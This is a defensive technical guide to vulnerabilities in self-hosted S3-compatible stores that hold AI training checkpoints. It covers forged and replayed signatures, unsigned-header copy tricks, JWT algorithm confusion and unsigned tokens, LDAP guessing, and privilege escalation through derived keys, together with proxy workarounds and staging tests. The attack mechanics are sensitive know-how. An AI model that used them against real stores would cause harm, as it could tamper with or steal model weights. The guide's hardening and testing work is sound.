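According to the advisories' summaries, an attacker could write to "any bucket", but the details show that a forged request had only the permissions of the account it named. In the example store, somebody who knew the trainer's access key could have overwritten `run-a`. The evaluator's access key would not have helped, because that account can't write. Somebody who knew the root access key could have tampered with every run.

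GitLab gives CVE-2026-41145 a severity score of 8.2, with a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. The attacker could not use the flaw to download a model, but could plant a malicious checkpoint that would run code on the GPU machines that loaded it.

Access keys are easy to find because people rarely treat them as secrets. They appear in presigned URLs, proxy logs, chat messages and notebooks. MinIO suggests limiting write permission to trusted accounts, but a training job needs that permission, and an attacker can carry out the attack with only the job's access key.

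### The workaround, and the clients it stops

For servers that an administrator can't update yet, MinIO recommends refusing the whole upload mode at a reverse proxy. It gave the same advice for the 2025 flaw. In nginx, the rule could look like this:

```
map $http_x_amz_content_sha256 $unsigned_trailer {
    default                                 0;
    "~*STREAMING-UNSIGNED-PAYLOAD-TRAILER"  1;
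}

server {
    if ($unsigned_trailer) { return 403 "upload mode blocked\n"; }
    # the existing rules follow here
}
```

The rule stops all three bypasses, because each needs this header value. It also stops legitimate uploads that use the unsigned-trailer mode. These are common, because Amazon's Python library boto3 has used this mode by default for uploads over HTTPS since version 1.36 (January 2025). A training job that uses boto3 would therefore fail the next time it tried to save a checkpoint.

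MinIO tells clients to switch to the signed variant, but boto3 did not support that variant when it made the unsigned mode the default. Setting the environment variable `AWS_REQUEST_CHECKSUM_CALCULATION` to `when_required` makes boto3 leave out the trailer, so ordinary uploads pass the proxy. The administrator should set this variable on the training machines, then save and reload a test checkpoint before turning on the rule.

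### A signed upload link with one header added

Suppose a contractor has to deliver a file of labels for the first training run. The trainer's account signs a link that allows one upload to `run-a/incoming/labels` within an hour. The signed text and the link's parameters contain this information:

```
method               PUT
path                 /checkpoints/run-a/incoming/labels
X-Amz-Credential     the trainer's access key, date, region, service
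X-Amz-Date           the time of signing
X-Amz-Expires        3600 seconds
X-Amz-SignedHeaders  host
```

When the contractor uses the link, the server rebuilds the canonical request, including only the headers named in `X-Amz-SignedHeaders`, here just `host`. Adding or changing any other header doesn't affect the signature, so a signature check alone can't detect it.

Unsigned headers can do harm because S3 headers can change the operation as well as describe the file. An upload and a copy both use the method `PUT`, and adding the header `x-amz-copy-source`, which names an existing object, turns an upload into a copy. AWS's *CopyObject* page therefore names it among the `x-amz-` headers that clients must sign. The server has to enforce that rule separately, by refusing any `x-amz-` header that is missing from the signed list.

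Ceph RGW did not enforce it. This flaw was CVE-2026-54330, the presigned-URL vulnerability described earlier, which two researchers at the Ceph company CLYSO reported. On an unpatched gateway, for example, the contractor could have added a header that made the uploaded object public. RGW also supports copying objects, which probably explains the high confidentiality rating.

*Ceph 20.2.4 and Ceph 19.2.6 are released with 4 security fixes* (McTaggart, 2026) scores the flaw 8.2, while OSV scores it 8.1. The scores differ because Ceph rates the attack as harder to carry out but with effects beyond the gateway. The difference has no practical importance. For older gateways, Debian's security tracker is more useful because it lists the packaged versions 16.2.15 and 18.2.7 as vulnerable.

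The code that SILO took over from MinIO had the same omission. In the example, the contractor could add a copy header naming the run's final weights as the source, and the signature would still match. The server would ignore the labels and use the trainer's read access to copy the weights to `run-a/incoming/labels`. If that location allowed anonymous reads, the contractor could then download the model.

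SILO calls this flaw SN-2026-011 and fixed it in its release of 16 September 2026. It affected both requests signed in the `Authorization` header and presigned URLs. Presigned URLs are the greater concern because people deliberately share them with outsiders.

An administrator can limit the damage from both flaws by using a separate account to sign upload links. In the example, that account's policy would allow only writing under `run-a/incoming/`, so an attempt to copy the weights would fail because the account can't read them. An administrator's key should never sign a link for somebody else, since that person could add a header and use the key's rights to every run.

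### When the Ceph fix refused honest clients

In ZeroServices' *When a CVE Fix Breaks Your Clients*, a hosting company describes installing Ceph's fix, starting the day after its release on 19 August 2026. The company upgraded one gateway at a time and tested between upgrades. Its own tools kept working, but about 5% of requests to one cluster began to fail. The company learned of the failures only when a customer reported that roughly a third of their uploads were being refused.

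Ceph's fix was stricter than Amazon's rule. It rejected a request if any header on its checklist was present but unsigned. The checklist included `Content-Type`, which identifies an object's file type for browsers. Clients are supposed to sign `Content-Type` under Amazon's specification, but S3 has never enforced this, and some clients had left it unsigned for years. Amazon's own PHP library only began signing it in version 3.385.3.

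ZeroServices had kept one gateway on the old release, out of service, and sent identical requests to both versions. The old gateway accepted an upload with an unsigned `Content-Type` header, while the new one returned a 403 error. The new gateway accepted the upload when the header was signed.

The company then turned on `rgw_sigv4_insecure`, an option that restores how Ceph previously handled headers, and the customer's uploads immediately worked again. ZeroServices preferred this to reinstalling the old release, which would have removed the update's three other security fixes. But the option also restores the behaviour that caused CVE-2026-54330, so an administrator who uses it should either stop issuing presigned upload links or accept that anyone holding one can add headers again.

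Updating the clients is safer. AI teams may have little to update, because the AWS command-line tool worked throughout and shares its signing code with boto3. When ZeroServices published its account, a corrected version of the fix was in Ceph's development branch but not yet in a release.

ZeroServices also considered removing unsigned `Content-Type` headers at its proxy. It decided against this because the gateway would have stored images under a generic file type, and the customer served them straight to browsers. Training software rarely uses a checkpoint's file type, so removing the header would do less harm in a checkpoint bucket. The proxy would have to keep any `Content-Type` header the client had signed, since removing a signed header breaks the signature.

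### Changed bodies and repeated requests

The person who signs an upload link often doesn't know the file's contents yet, so most links leave the request body unsigned. If the signer knows the contents, they can include the file's hash in what they sign, and the link should then work only for that body.

SILO found that this protection failed in the code that handles many requests other than ordinary uploads. The server used the hash from a header to check the signature but never compared that hash with the body, so the signature would still match if someone sent the original hash with a different body. SILO reproduced this flaw, SN-2026-012, with a presigned request to set a bucket policy. Someone given a link to install a harmless policy could have used it to install one that lets everyone read `checkpoints`.

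Few organisations give out presigned links for bucket policies, so this flaw was probably much less dangerous in practice than the copy-header flaw. SILO fixed it in the same September release, and a body that doesn't match its signed hash now causes the error `XAmzContentSHA256Mismatch`.

An attacker can also capture a valid request and resend it. SigV4 limits this with a timestamp. AWS accepts the signed parts of an ordinary request for 15 minutes, and warns that anyone who captures the request can change its unsigned parts during that time. If the body is unsigned, the attacker can upload a different checkpoint under the original name. Encryption in transit prevents attackers from reading the request on the network, but not from a compromised proxy or a debugging log.

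Some servers have not enforced the time limit. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68671* (2026) describes a flaw in lakeFS, which adds version control to stored data and has its own S3 interface. lakeFS didn't check the timestamps on requests, so a captured request worked until an administrator replaced the account's keys.

MinIO's unsigned-trailer mode also had a replay flaw. SILO labels it SN-2026-023, rates it high severity, and fixed it in its release of 12 November 2026. It was the fourth numbered flaw in the handling of this mode, after the three bypasses.

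SN-2026-023 also covers missing values for policy conditions about signatures. AWS's *Amazon S3 Signature Version 4 Authentication Specific Policy Keys* describes two useful ones. One limits the age of a signature, which can otherwise be up to seven days for a presigned URL. The other, `s3:x-amz-content-sha256`, lets a bucket policy refuse uploads with unsigned bodies.

On an affected MinIO or SILO server, a policy that relied on such a condition may not have worked for unsigned-trailer uploads. Like the proxy rule, a condition that refuses all unsigned bodies also blocks boto3's default uploads. Administrators who want either condition should test it with the modes their clients use.

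### A signed form that could write to another bucket

S3 also has an upload method for web pages. The site's owner signs a short document specifying which bucket and object names a visitor may use, and the visitor's browser sends it with the file in a form.

In 2023, Lucas Henry of DigitalOcean found that visitors could get around the bucket restriction on Ceph. They only had to add a form field called `bucket` containing the name of the permitted bucket (McTaggart, 2023, *CVE-2023-43040 Ceph*). The gateway checked this field against the signed document, then stored the file in the bucket the request was addressed to, even if that was a different bucket.

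Suppose a web page collects feedback from testers in a bucket called `feedback`, and the key that signs the form can also write to `checkpoints`. A tester could then upload a file to `checkpoints`. The signed document's limits on object names should still have applied, so a form that only accepted names beginning with `feedback/` would not have let the tester replace an existing checkpoint.

Skrabec (2023) explains in *CVE-2023-43040 rgw* that the repaired gateway sets the bucket to its real value after reading the form and ignores the form's bucket field. Red Hat shipped the fix for version 6.1 of its Ceph product in October 2023 but did not fix version 5.3 until February 2024. Giving each public form its own signing key, with access to only one bucket, would have made the flaw harmless.

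### Tests that should fail

Testing with ordinary clients misses most of these flaws, because those clients sign their requests correctly. ZeroServices' tests had this weakness. A useful test starts with a correctly signed request, changes one thing after signing, and checks that the server rejects the changed request.

These tests should run on a staging copy that has the same release and settings as the real store, but its own keys and no real checkpoints, because a vulnerable server may accept an upload it should reject and overwrite data. Before each test, the unchanged request should succeed. Otherwise, a refusal could have an unrelated cause.

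| Test | What to change | Expected refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong signature | one character of the signature | 403, `SignatureDoesNotMatch` |
| Missing signature | remove the access key and signature, and use a private bucket | 403, `AccessDenied` |
| Extra unsigned header | add a harmless `x-amz-meta-` header without signing it | `AccessDenied`, normally with 403 |
| Changed body, signed hash | one byte of the file | 400, `XAmzContentSHA256Mismatch` |
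| Changed body, signed chunks | one byte of a chunk | 403, `SignatureDoesNotMatch` |
| Expired link | use a one-minute link after two minutes | 403, `AccessDenied` |
| Old request | resend a header-signed request after 20 minutes | 403, `RequestTimeTooSkewed` |

Error names can differ between servers, and any clear refusal is acceptable, but a 200 status is not. A 500 error also needs investigation, because the server may have stored the object before it failed.

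The wrong-signature test has to cover every upload routine, because MinIO's single-object routine checked signatures in 2025 while its archive routine did not. MinIO and its descendants have separate routines for single objects, parts of large objects and archives. Each needs testing in both the basic and unsigned-trailer modes, with the credentials in the header and then in the query string. SILO always rejects unsigned-trailer requests with query-string credentials, so even the unchanged request should fail in that combination.

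After the archive test, the tester should list the bucket to check that the server created no objects. On Ceph and any other server that accepts browser forms, the tester should also send a form signed for one bucket to a different bucket.

In either unsigned mode, if the tester alters the file but leaves the old checksum in the trailer, the server should report a checksum error. If the tester also updates the checksum, the upload will succeed, which is the intended behavior. A team that can't accept this for checkpoints needs signed bodies.

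ZeroServices now runs a fixed set of signed and unsigned requests against each gateway every hour. It also plans to add an alert for when a gateway's error rate rises above its recent level, because fixed tests find only problems that someone anticipated. Both are worth copying, and the tests should always run after an upgrade.

Testers should send the test requests directly to the storage server before sending them through the proxy. A proxy rule can make a vulnerable server look fixed, but the flaw would be exploitable again as soon as somebody changed the rule or a client bypassed the proxy.

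A proxy also has no secret keys, so it can't tell a forged signature from a real one. It can only refuse requests by their visible features, which it must decrypt the traffic to see. The unsigned-trailer rule works because the vulnerable requests all contain the same fixed text. A similar rule could refuse `x-amz-copy-source` on any request with a signature in its query string, since few sites use presigned links for copying. This would stop the theft described for SN-2026-011 when it uses a presigned link, but not when the request is signed in the `Authorization` header, because ordinary copies signed that way also need `x-amz-copy-source`. On Ceph, all other unsigned headers would still take effect.

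## Setting up outside logins and derived keys

A valid signature proves that a client holds a secret key, but not that the store should have given the client that key. If the store issues temporary keys after a company login, there are fewer permanent keys to lose. But the store then has to check proof of identity from another system, and both MinIO and Ceph RGW have accepted proof that anyone with the right knowledge could forge.

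### From a company login to a temporary key

A company usually keeps its accounts in an identity provider, such as Keycloak or Microsoft Entra ID. OpenID Connect (OIDC) is the usual standard for letting other systems rely on its logins. After a successful login, the provider issues a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short signed document. The evaluator's token could contain this information:

```
header      alg     RS256                    the signing method
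            kid     2026-11                  which key made the signature
claims      iss     https://login.internal   the provider
            sub     evaluator                who logged in
            aud     checkpoint-store         the intended recipient
            exp     14:00 today              when the token expires
            policy  read-all-runs            the policy to apply
signature   made with the provider's private key
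```

The evaluator's program sends the token to the store's STS interface, which on MinIO shares a port with S3. The store then does the following:

1. It downloads the provider's public keys from an address that the administrator configured.
2. It checks the token's signature, expiry time and intended recipient.
3. It finds the policy for this user, here from the `policy` claim. Ceph uses roles instead, and each role lists the logins it trusts.
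4. It returns an access key, a secret key, a session token and an expiry date.

The program signs its S3 requests with these keys as usual. The provider is no longer involved, so locking the evaluator's company account doesn't normally stop a key that the store has already issued from working.

With LDAP, an older protocol for querying a company directory, the user sends the store a name and password instead of a token, and the store checks them against the directory. The store therefore handles company passwords, which it never receives with OIDC.

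### The token that chose its own check

With RS256, the provider signs tokens with a private key and the store checks them with the matching public key, which can't produce signatures. With HS256, the same secret signs and checks tokens, so anyone who can check a token can also forge one. Whoever writes a token chooses the method named in its header, so the server must decide in advance which methods it will accept.

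MinIO accepted tokens signed with either a shared secret or the provider's private key, which caused the forged-login flaw, CVE-2026-33322. The shared secret was the client secret, a password that the store uses to identify itself to the provider. According to SILO, MinIO put this secret on the same list as the provider's public keys. An attacker who knew the secret could use it to sign a forged token with HS256, then exchange the token for a working key with a policy of their choice, including `consoleAdmin`.

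This kind of mistake is called algorithm confusion. MinIO checked the signature, which was correct, but it treated a password that identifies the store as proof of a user's identity.

The official record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33322* (2026), dates the flaw to `RELEASE.2022-11-08T05-27-07Z`. The AIStor fix of 17 March 2026 came more than three years later.

MinIO's advisory, as copied in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-33322*, calls the client secret "more accessible than commonly assumed". It is often stored in Kubernetes secrets, configuration backups and the notes of whoever set up the provider. The 2023 credential leak could expose it too, so a team that changed only the root password in response might have left attackers another way to become administrators until 2026.

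The severity scores give this precondition little or no weight. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-33322* (2026) lists a CVSS score of 9.8 under version 3 and 9.2 under version 4. The version 3 rating in GitLab's *CVE-2026-33322* (2026) describes an attack that requires no special difficulty or prior access, as if the client secret were public. The CVSS 3.1 rules give the need to obtain a shared secret as an example of high attack complexity. Rating the complexity as high would lower the version 3 score to 8.1, from critical to high severity. The version 4 rating includes a precondition, but it lowers the score by only a tenth of a point.

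For most stores, 8.1 is the fairer figure. Operators should treat the flaw as critical if their client secret has already leaked, and stores that don't use OIDC aren't exposed. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-33322* includes a CISA assessment that found no exploitation. It also gives a 0.03% estimated chance of exploitation within 30 days. That estimate covers attacks across the internet, so it is little help in judging the risk from a former employee who knows the secret.

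SILO's developers wrote a setting that would have let administrators keep HS256, but removed it before release because turning it on would again have let anyone with the client secret impersonate any user. SILO now uses only the provider's public keys and accepts RS256, RS384, RS512, ES256, ES384 and ES512. Logins will stop working for any company that upgrades while its provider still signs with an HS method.

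### Ceph accepted tokens without a signature

The JWT standard also allows `none` as a signing method, for tokens that are already protected some other way. Ceph RGW accepted these unsigned tokens from anyone. *Bug 2323276* (McTaggart, 2024), in Red Hat's bug tracker, contains a copy of the original report by a penetration tester who found the flaw on a customer's system that used Keycloak as the identity provider.

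This flaw, CVE-2024-48916, was easier to exploit than MinIO's because the attacker didn't need a secret. However, the gateway had to have OIDC logins set up, and the forged token had to match a role that trusted the provider. Rapid7's *CVE-2024-48916* gives the flaw a score of 8.1, compared with 9.8 for MinIO's. The score is based on two assumptions, that the attacker already has some access and that they cannot affect availability. The second is too optimistic, because an attacker could obtain a role that allows them to delete checkpoints.

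The official record is also misleading about fixes. MITRE's *CVE-2024-48916*, published in July 2025, covers versions up to 19.2.3 and says that no patched version was known. But Debian published a fix on 9 December 2024, and Ubuntu did so on 6 January 2025. McTaggart's *Bug 2323279* (2024) dates Red Hat's fix to 11 December 2024. A scanner that relies on the official range will flag these repaired packages. Administrators can check their distributor's advisory, then send an unsigned token to a staging gateway to confirm that the gateway refuses it.

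### Guessing directory passwords through the store

In CVE-2026-33419, MinIO's LDAP login returned different errors for an unknown user and a wrong password, and it didn't limit attempts. Anyone who could reach the STS interface could therefore test a list of usernames to find which existed, then guess their passwords. A correct guess revealed a company password that probably worked on other systems too.

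SILO's developers took three rounds to fix it. In the first, they made SILO return the same error in both cases and limited failed attempts by source address and by username. They then found that successful logins also counted toward the limits, and that clients could forge a source address in a header. They fixed both problems before the April release.

The username limit let an attacker who knew the trainer's username lock the trainer out by making a few failed login attempts each minute from anywhere. At a site whose training jobs log in through LDAP, this could have stopped a run from saving checkpoints. SILO removed the username limit in June and kept the limit by source address.

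An attacker with many addresses can therefore still spread guesses at one account across them. Each server also counts attempts separately, so a cluster of 16 servers allows 16 times as many as one. SILO acknowledges that response times may still reveal whether a user exists. It does not send a dummy directory request for unknown names, because that would put more load on the directory.

MinIO had another LDAP flaw, CVE-2025-27414, in its support for SFTP, a file-transfer protocol that runs over SSH. Users could log in with an SSH key if the directory listed the matching public key. If the directory listed no public key for a user, MinIO accepted any key. An attacker needed three things:

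- a server with SFTP turned on and LDAP as its login provider
- the name of a directory user with no registered SSH key
- a MinIO policy attached to that user or to one of their groups

The attacker could then use SFTP to do whatever that policy allowed. The different login errors would have helped the attacker meet the second condition by revealing which names existed. MinIO fixed the SFTP flaw in February 2025, and SILO confirms that the last open-source release includes the fix.

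### Limits on derived keys that disappeared

A user can create more key pairs, called service accounts, and attach an inline policy to each one. The key should be able to do only what both the user's policy and the inline policy allow. A session policy can similarly restrict a temporary key. For example, an administrator could derive a key from the trainer's account that may only write under `run-a/incoming/`.

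NVD's *CVE-2025-62506 Detail* describes a flaw that let holders of restricted MinIO keys create new service accounts for the same user, with all of that user's rights. MinIO normally lets users manage their own keys, so for these operations it checked only whether a policy explicitly forbade the action. An inline policy usually lists what is allowed and forbids nothing, so the request would usually pass this check. If the user was root, the new key gave access to every run.

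MinIO fixed this in its last open-source release by requiring the restricted key's policy to allow the operation explicitly. Keys created earlier remain valid after the upgrade, so SILO's *CVE-2025-62506* advises administrators to look for service accounts created with restricted keys and revoke any that nobody authorised.

That repair did not cover keys whose inline policy allowed key management. In SN-2026-017, such a key could still create another key with broader rights or remove the restriction from an existing one. An administrator other than root could also change or delete keys derived from the root account. Since its release of 18 October 2026, SILO has blocked any key with a session policy from creating or updating service accounts. Scripts that use such keys for these tasks now get a 403 error.

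SN-2026-021, which SILO rates high severity and fixed on 12 November 2026, could expand a key's rights without any attacker involved. Updating a service account without including a policy removed its existing inline policy. Someone who edited only a key's description, for example, could have unknowingly given it all of its parent's rights.

In the same release, SILO fixed SN-2026-025, a flaw that could turn disabled keys back on when an administrator imported a saved set of accounts. This is especially dangerous after an intrusion, when an administrator may disable a stolen key and then restore other accounts from a backup. The web console also had a fault that froze inherited policies, so a key probably kept a fixed copy of its parent's policy instead of following changes to it.

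In three of the four cases, a restricted key, or a key created with it, could gain the parent account's rights. The best protection is therefore to give the parent account few rights. A key for `run-a` should come from an account that can reach only `run-a`, even though deriving all keys from one administrator and limiting each with an inline policy is more convenient.

### Why deleted keys came back

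Every server in a cluster keeps a copy of the accounts in memory so it can check requests quickly. Some organisations also run several clusters, or sites, that copy account changes to each other. When an administrator deletes a key, the deletion has to reach every server at every site.

Suppose an administrator deletes the trainer's key at site A while the connection to site B is down. Site B still has the key, along with an older message about it that site A hasn't received. If site A kept no record of the deletion, it treats the key as new when the message arrives and creates it again.

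SILO calls this flaw SN-2026-013. Deleted users and policies could return in the same way. Recreating a deleted account could also restore old permissions, because keys derived from the original account referred to it by name.

SILO's release of 16 September 2026 fixes this by keeping a permanent record of each deletion, called a tombstone. Changes also carry revision numbers, so a server can recognise and ignore old messages. Derived keys now record when an administrator last revoked their parent's keys, and keys derived before that revocation stay invalid even if somebody recreates the parent.

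The command that revokes a user's temporary keys had a separate fault. It searched only the memory of the server that received it and didn't reliably notify the other servers and sites. SILO fixed this on 18 October, and the command now revokes every matching key known to the cluster and issued before the revocation. It doesn't affect keys issued later, so an intruder can log in again straight afterwards unless the administrator blocks new logins first.

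Older servers don't support tombstones, so all servers and sites have to upgrade together. The account export from `mcli admin cluster iam export` omits tombstones, so a cluster rebuilt from it has no record of earlier deletions. A full copy of the account storage includes the tombstones. SILO's *Release Notes* (2026) also advise testing LDAP and OIDC logins after an upgrade.

### Choosing a login for the trainer and the evaluator

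OIDC is better than LDAP for human users because it keeps their passwords away from the store and lets the provider require a second factor. LDAP makes sense only where the company has no OIDC provider.

A training job can't type a password, but a Kubernetes cluster can issue it a signed token and replace the token before it expires. Administrators can usually configure an OIDC-capable store to trust the cluster as an identity provider. The store can then safely distinguish the trainer from the evaluator by the token's subject (`sub`), which Kubernetes sets to the identity under which the job runs. The cluster must also prevent ordinary users from running jobs under the evaluator's identity. The token's intended recipient (`aud`) isn't a safe way to distinguish them, because the person who writes the job's specification chooses it.

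The administrator should select RS256 or ES256 on the provider. Since October, SILO has refused RSA keys longer than 4096 bits, because checking specially crafted keys could use too much processor time. Longer keys need to be replaced before an upgrade.

A staging store with its own client secret can show whether the checks work:

| Token sent to the STS interface | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Correct token | temporary key |
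| One character of the signature changed | refusal |
| Method `none` and no signature | refusal |
| HS256, signed with the staging client secret | refusal |
| Expired token | refusal |
| Valid token issued for another application | refusal |

The last test matters because a company's identity provider issues tokens for many applications. If the store didn't check each token's intended recipient, the operator of an internal wiki could use visitors' tokens to log in to the store as them.

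After installing the fix for CVE-2026-33322, the administrator should also change the client secret. SILO recommends this if the secret may have leaked, but it is worth doing regardless, because it takes little work and few teams can be sure who has seen the secret.

For LDAP, the directory should limit failed logins for the whole company, since it receives the attempts made through every server. A strict lockout would let attackers block the trainer again, so a growing delay between attempts is safer. SILO's limit by source address also needs the reverse proxy's address in `MINIO_API_TRUSTED_PROXIES`. Otherwise, all clients behind the proxy appear to share one address, and one person's failed logins can block everyone.

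Sites that still run an unpatched server can slow down guessing at the proxy. MinIO's STS requests go to the address `/`, which ordinary uploads and downloads don't use. In nginx, the rule could look like this:

```
limit_req_zone $binary_remote_addr zone=logins:10m rate=10r/m;

location = / {
    limit_req  zone=logins burst=10 nodelay;
    proxy_pass https://minio_nodes;
}
```

The first line belongs outside the `server` block. Sites that put the bucket name in the host name can't use this rule unchanged, because it would also slow down listing objects. MinIO's documentation shows LDAP logins with the password in the URL, and proxies normally log URLs, so the proxy should leave the query string out of its logs for these requests.

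### Short keys and long training runs

A short key lifetime does little to stop the theft of a checkpoint that already exists. At 10 gigabits a second, someone with a 15-minute key can copy the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model eight times. Expiry does prevent later use of keys that turn up in old logs, crash reports or backups. It also forces an intruder to keep their access to the job to steal or alter later checkpoints.

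The drawback of short-lived keys is that a training job has to keep renewing them. A 30-day run with one-hour keys needs about 720 renewals, and if one fails, the job may be unable to save its next checkpoint. Several weeks of training could therefore depend on an identity provider that the company may have built for office logins.

A longer key lifetime makes interruptions from failed renewals less frequent but doesn't prevent them. Amazon's boto3 library starts trying to renew a key 15 minutes before it expires, and reports an error if it still has no new one 10 minutes before expiry. An outage of little more than five minutes at the wrong time can therefore interrupt a save, whether the key lasts one hour or twelve.

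Renewing early solves the problem. If a key lasts 12 hours and the job renews it every hour, the job can keep running through an outage of at least 11 hours. With boto3, a small helper program can do this through the `credential_process` setting. The helper keeps the 12-hour key but reports an earlier expiry time, so boto3 runs the helper again regularly. If the provider is down, the helper returns the old key.

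A twelve-hour key is reasonable for the trainer, since a failed save can lose a lot of work and the key can access only `run-a`. One hour suits the evaluator better, because its key can read every run and an interrupted evaluation is usually easy to repeat. Amazon and Ceph limit a role's session to 12 hours, while MinIO allows longer ones. The client requests the duration, so the administrator should check the expiry time of a key the store has issued.

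Training software that reads its keys from environment variables, as Red Hat's does, can't renew them this way, because another program can't change those variables once the job has started. Such a job needs a service account that expires a few days after the run's planned end. The account's parent should have access only to `run-a`, and the administrator should delete the key as soon as the run finishes. A stolen key could work for weeks but could harm only one run. This is still safer than giving the job a temporary key with access to every run.

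### Testing revocation on every server

A key that fails on one server may still work on another, so a test through the proxy isn't enough. The administrator can create a test identity with access to an empty bucket named `revocation-test`, put its temporary key in the environment, and contact each server from the private network:

```
for node in store1 store2 store3 store4; do
  echo "$node"
  aws --endpoint-url "https://$node.internal:9000" \
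      s3 ls s3://revocation-test/ && echo "accepted"
done
```

The full test has these steps:

1. Run the loop and confirm that every server at every site accepts the key.
2. Disconnect one site, if there are several.
3. Block the test identity at the provider and confirm that it can't log in again.
4. Revoke its temporary keys and delete its service accounts, using only one server.
5. Run the loop again. Every connected server should refuse the key.
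6. Reconnect the missing site, wait for the sites to exchange their changes, and repeat the loop.
7. Restart one server and repeat the loop.
8. Recreate the identity under the same name and try the old keys once more.

The key must not expire during these steps, or the refusals may only be due to expiry. The same steps should be repeated with a service account, because the store keeps service accounts separately from temporary keys.

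The disconnected site will probably keep accepting the key until step 6 because it hasn't received the deletion. During a real incident, the administrator would have to revoke the key there as well, or block clients from reaching that site until the connection returns.

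## Writing policies that work as they would on Amazon S3

Once a store has checked a request's signature and identified the account, policies determine what that account may do. Administrators often copy these policies from Amazon's documentation, and self-hosted servers accept the same JSON but can fail to enforce all of it. Some servers leave out parts of Amazon's policy system, and several have had bugs that changed the effect of correctly written policies.

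### Features that other servers leave out

On Amazon S3, a Deny in a bucket policy overrides whatever an account's own policy allows. Open-source MinIO instead applies the bucket policy only to requests that carry no key, a code path that SILO (2026) describes as "used for anonymous access". It checks signed requests only against the policies attached to the account.

On MinIO, a bucket policy on `checkpoints` that denies deletion to everyone has no effect on accounts that already have permission to delete. The administrator has to put the Deny in the user or group policies instead.

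| Amazon feature | Open-source MinIO (October 2025) | Ceph RGW (19 and 20 series) |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket policies | apply only to requests without a key | also apply to signed requests |
| Accounts named in a bucket policy | no effect, only "everyone" works | work, with a Ceph tenant in place of Amazon's account number |
| Access control lists | not supported | supported |
| Public access block | not supported, returns an error | supported |
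| Conditions | many, but clients could forge some values | a smaller set than Amazon's |

An access control list (ACL) is an older way to share a bucket or a single object. An upload script that marks each file `public-read` exposes the files on Ceph, but they stay private on MinIO. Auditors of a Ceph store therefore have to read the ACLs as well as the policies.

Amazon's public access block setting overrides any policy or ACL that would open a bucket to the public. MinIO refuses the request to turn it on. If a setup script ignores that error, the administrator may think the block is on when it isn't.

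A Ceph tenant is a separate group of users and buckets. A policy copied from Amazon with its account number unchanged probably matches no Ceph user, so its grants and prohibitions don't apply to the intended users.

SILO's compatibility audit of August 2026 lists no change to the first four rows of the MinIO column. RustFS is harder to describe in a table because it went from its second beta in May to a release candidate by August. RustFS administrators should test the release they have installed.

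### Which gaps let people in

A gap fails closed if the server refuses something Amazon would allow, and fails open if it allows something Amazon would refuse. Users soon complain about a refusal, but nobody complains about having too much access. The direction depends on the kind of statement:

| What the server does | Effect on an Allow | Effect on a Deny |
|---|---|---|
| Never finds that the statement matches | fails closed | fails open |
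| Ignores the statement's condition | fails open | fails closed |

A flaw in RustFS made some Deny statements fail open. RustFS can pass access decisions to an outside program, Open Policy Agent (OPA). According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73285* (2026), RustFS left the object's tags out of its requests to OPA, so OPA treated every tagged object as untagged. If a policy denied the evaluator access to objects tagged `unreleased`, that Deny never matched. The flaw affected versions from `1.0.0-alpha.64` until `1.0.0-rc.1` fixed it.

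A Deny can be safer if it uses `StringNotEquals`, which on Amazon also matches when the value is missing. A policy that denies access unless the tag equals `released` would therefore refuse the request if the server lost the tag.

### One listing request on two servers

The trainer's policy from the earlier example needs one more action for large uploads:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
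    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject",
                 "s3:AbortMultipartUpload"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::checkpoints/run-a/*" },
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::checkpoints",
      "Condition": { "StringLike": { "s3:prefix": "run-a/*" } } }
  ]
}
```

`s3:AbortMultipartUpload` lets the trainer's library delete the parts of a failed upload. Without it, the parts of an interrupted checkpoint can stay on the drives, and an ordinary listing doesn't show them.

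The evaluator reads every run, so its policy needs no condition:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::checkpoints/*" },
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::checkpoints" }
  ]
}
```

Suppose somebody with the trainer's key asks for the names of all objects under `run-b/`. They also add an HTTP header called `Prefix` with the value `run-a/`. Amazon has no use for such a header, but MinIO's code confused it with the real prefix:

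| Step | Amazon | MinIO's code before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | valid | valid |
| Matching Deny | none | none |
| Statement on objects | no match, different action | no match, different action |
| Action and bucket in the listing statement | match | match |
| Value compared with `run-a/*` | `run-b/`, from the query | `run-a/`, from the header |
| Answer | refused | the names under `run-b/` |

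This was SN-2026-003. MinIO kept the condition values it had worked out itself in the same table as the headers sent by the client. When it looked up a value, it tried the spelling used for headers first, so the client's `Prefix` took priority over the server's `prefix`.

The signature check could not prevent this, because anyone holding the trainer's key can sign any header. The later rule against unsigned `x-amz-` headers wouldn't have helped either, because it doesn't cover `Prefix`.

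In the example, the trainer can see the names of another run's files but can't download them, because the `Resource` line limits downloads and the header doesn't affect that line. Policies that used conditions to restrict more than listing were at greater risk, because the same fault let clients replace the time, the username, the user's groups and the indication of whether the connection was encrypted. Someone whose access was due to expire could have extended it by sending a false time.

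The policy library now looks for the exact name first, and the server now takes each value from the part of the request that it will act on. The SILO (2026) release of 4 August contains both changes. SILO copied the library change from MinIO's own library, so AIStor probably has at least that change.

Attackers could exploit a related flaw without a false header. A bucket can keep earlier versions of an object, each with its own ID, and a policy can deny access to a particular version. SILO explains that MinIO checked the ID against the policy exactly as the client sent it, then removed any spaces before fetching the object. A request with a space after the ID therefore bypassed the Deny and reached the protected version.

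MinIO also filled in an empty version ID when the client sent none, so a `Null` condition, which tests whether a value is absent, gave the wrong answer. SILO fixed this for version IDs in August, but its audit that month found the same problem with `username`, `userid`, `signatureversion` and `authType`. Administrators should avoid `Null` conditions on those four keys unless a test shows that they work.

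### A grant on objects that reached the bucket's settings

Amazon distinguishes a bucket from its contents. `arn:aws:s3:::checkpoints` is the bucket, and `arn:aws:s3:::checkpoints/*` is every object in it. An administrator who wants to give a team full control of its files, but not of the bucket, might allow `s3:*` on `arn:aws:s3:::checkpoints/*`.

On MinIO, that grant on `checkpoints/*` also covered the bucket's settings. A request to change a setting has no object name, so MinIO compared the policy with the bucket's name followed by a slash, `checkpoints/`. The asterisk can match an empty string, so the policy applied.

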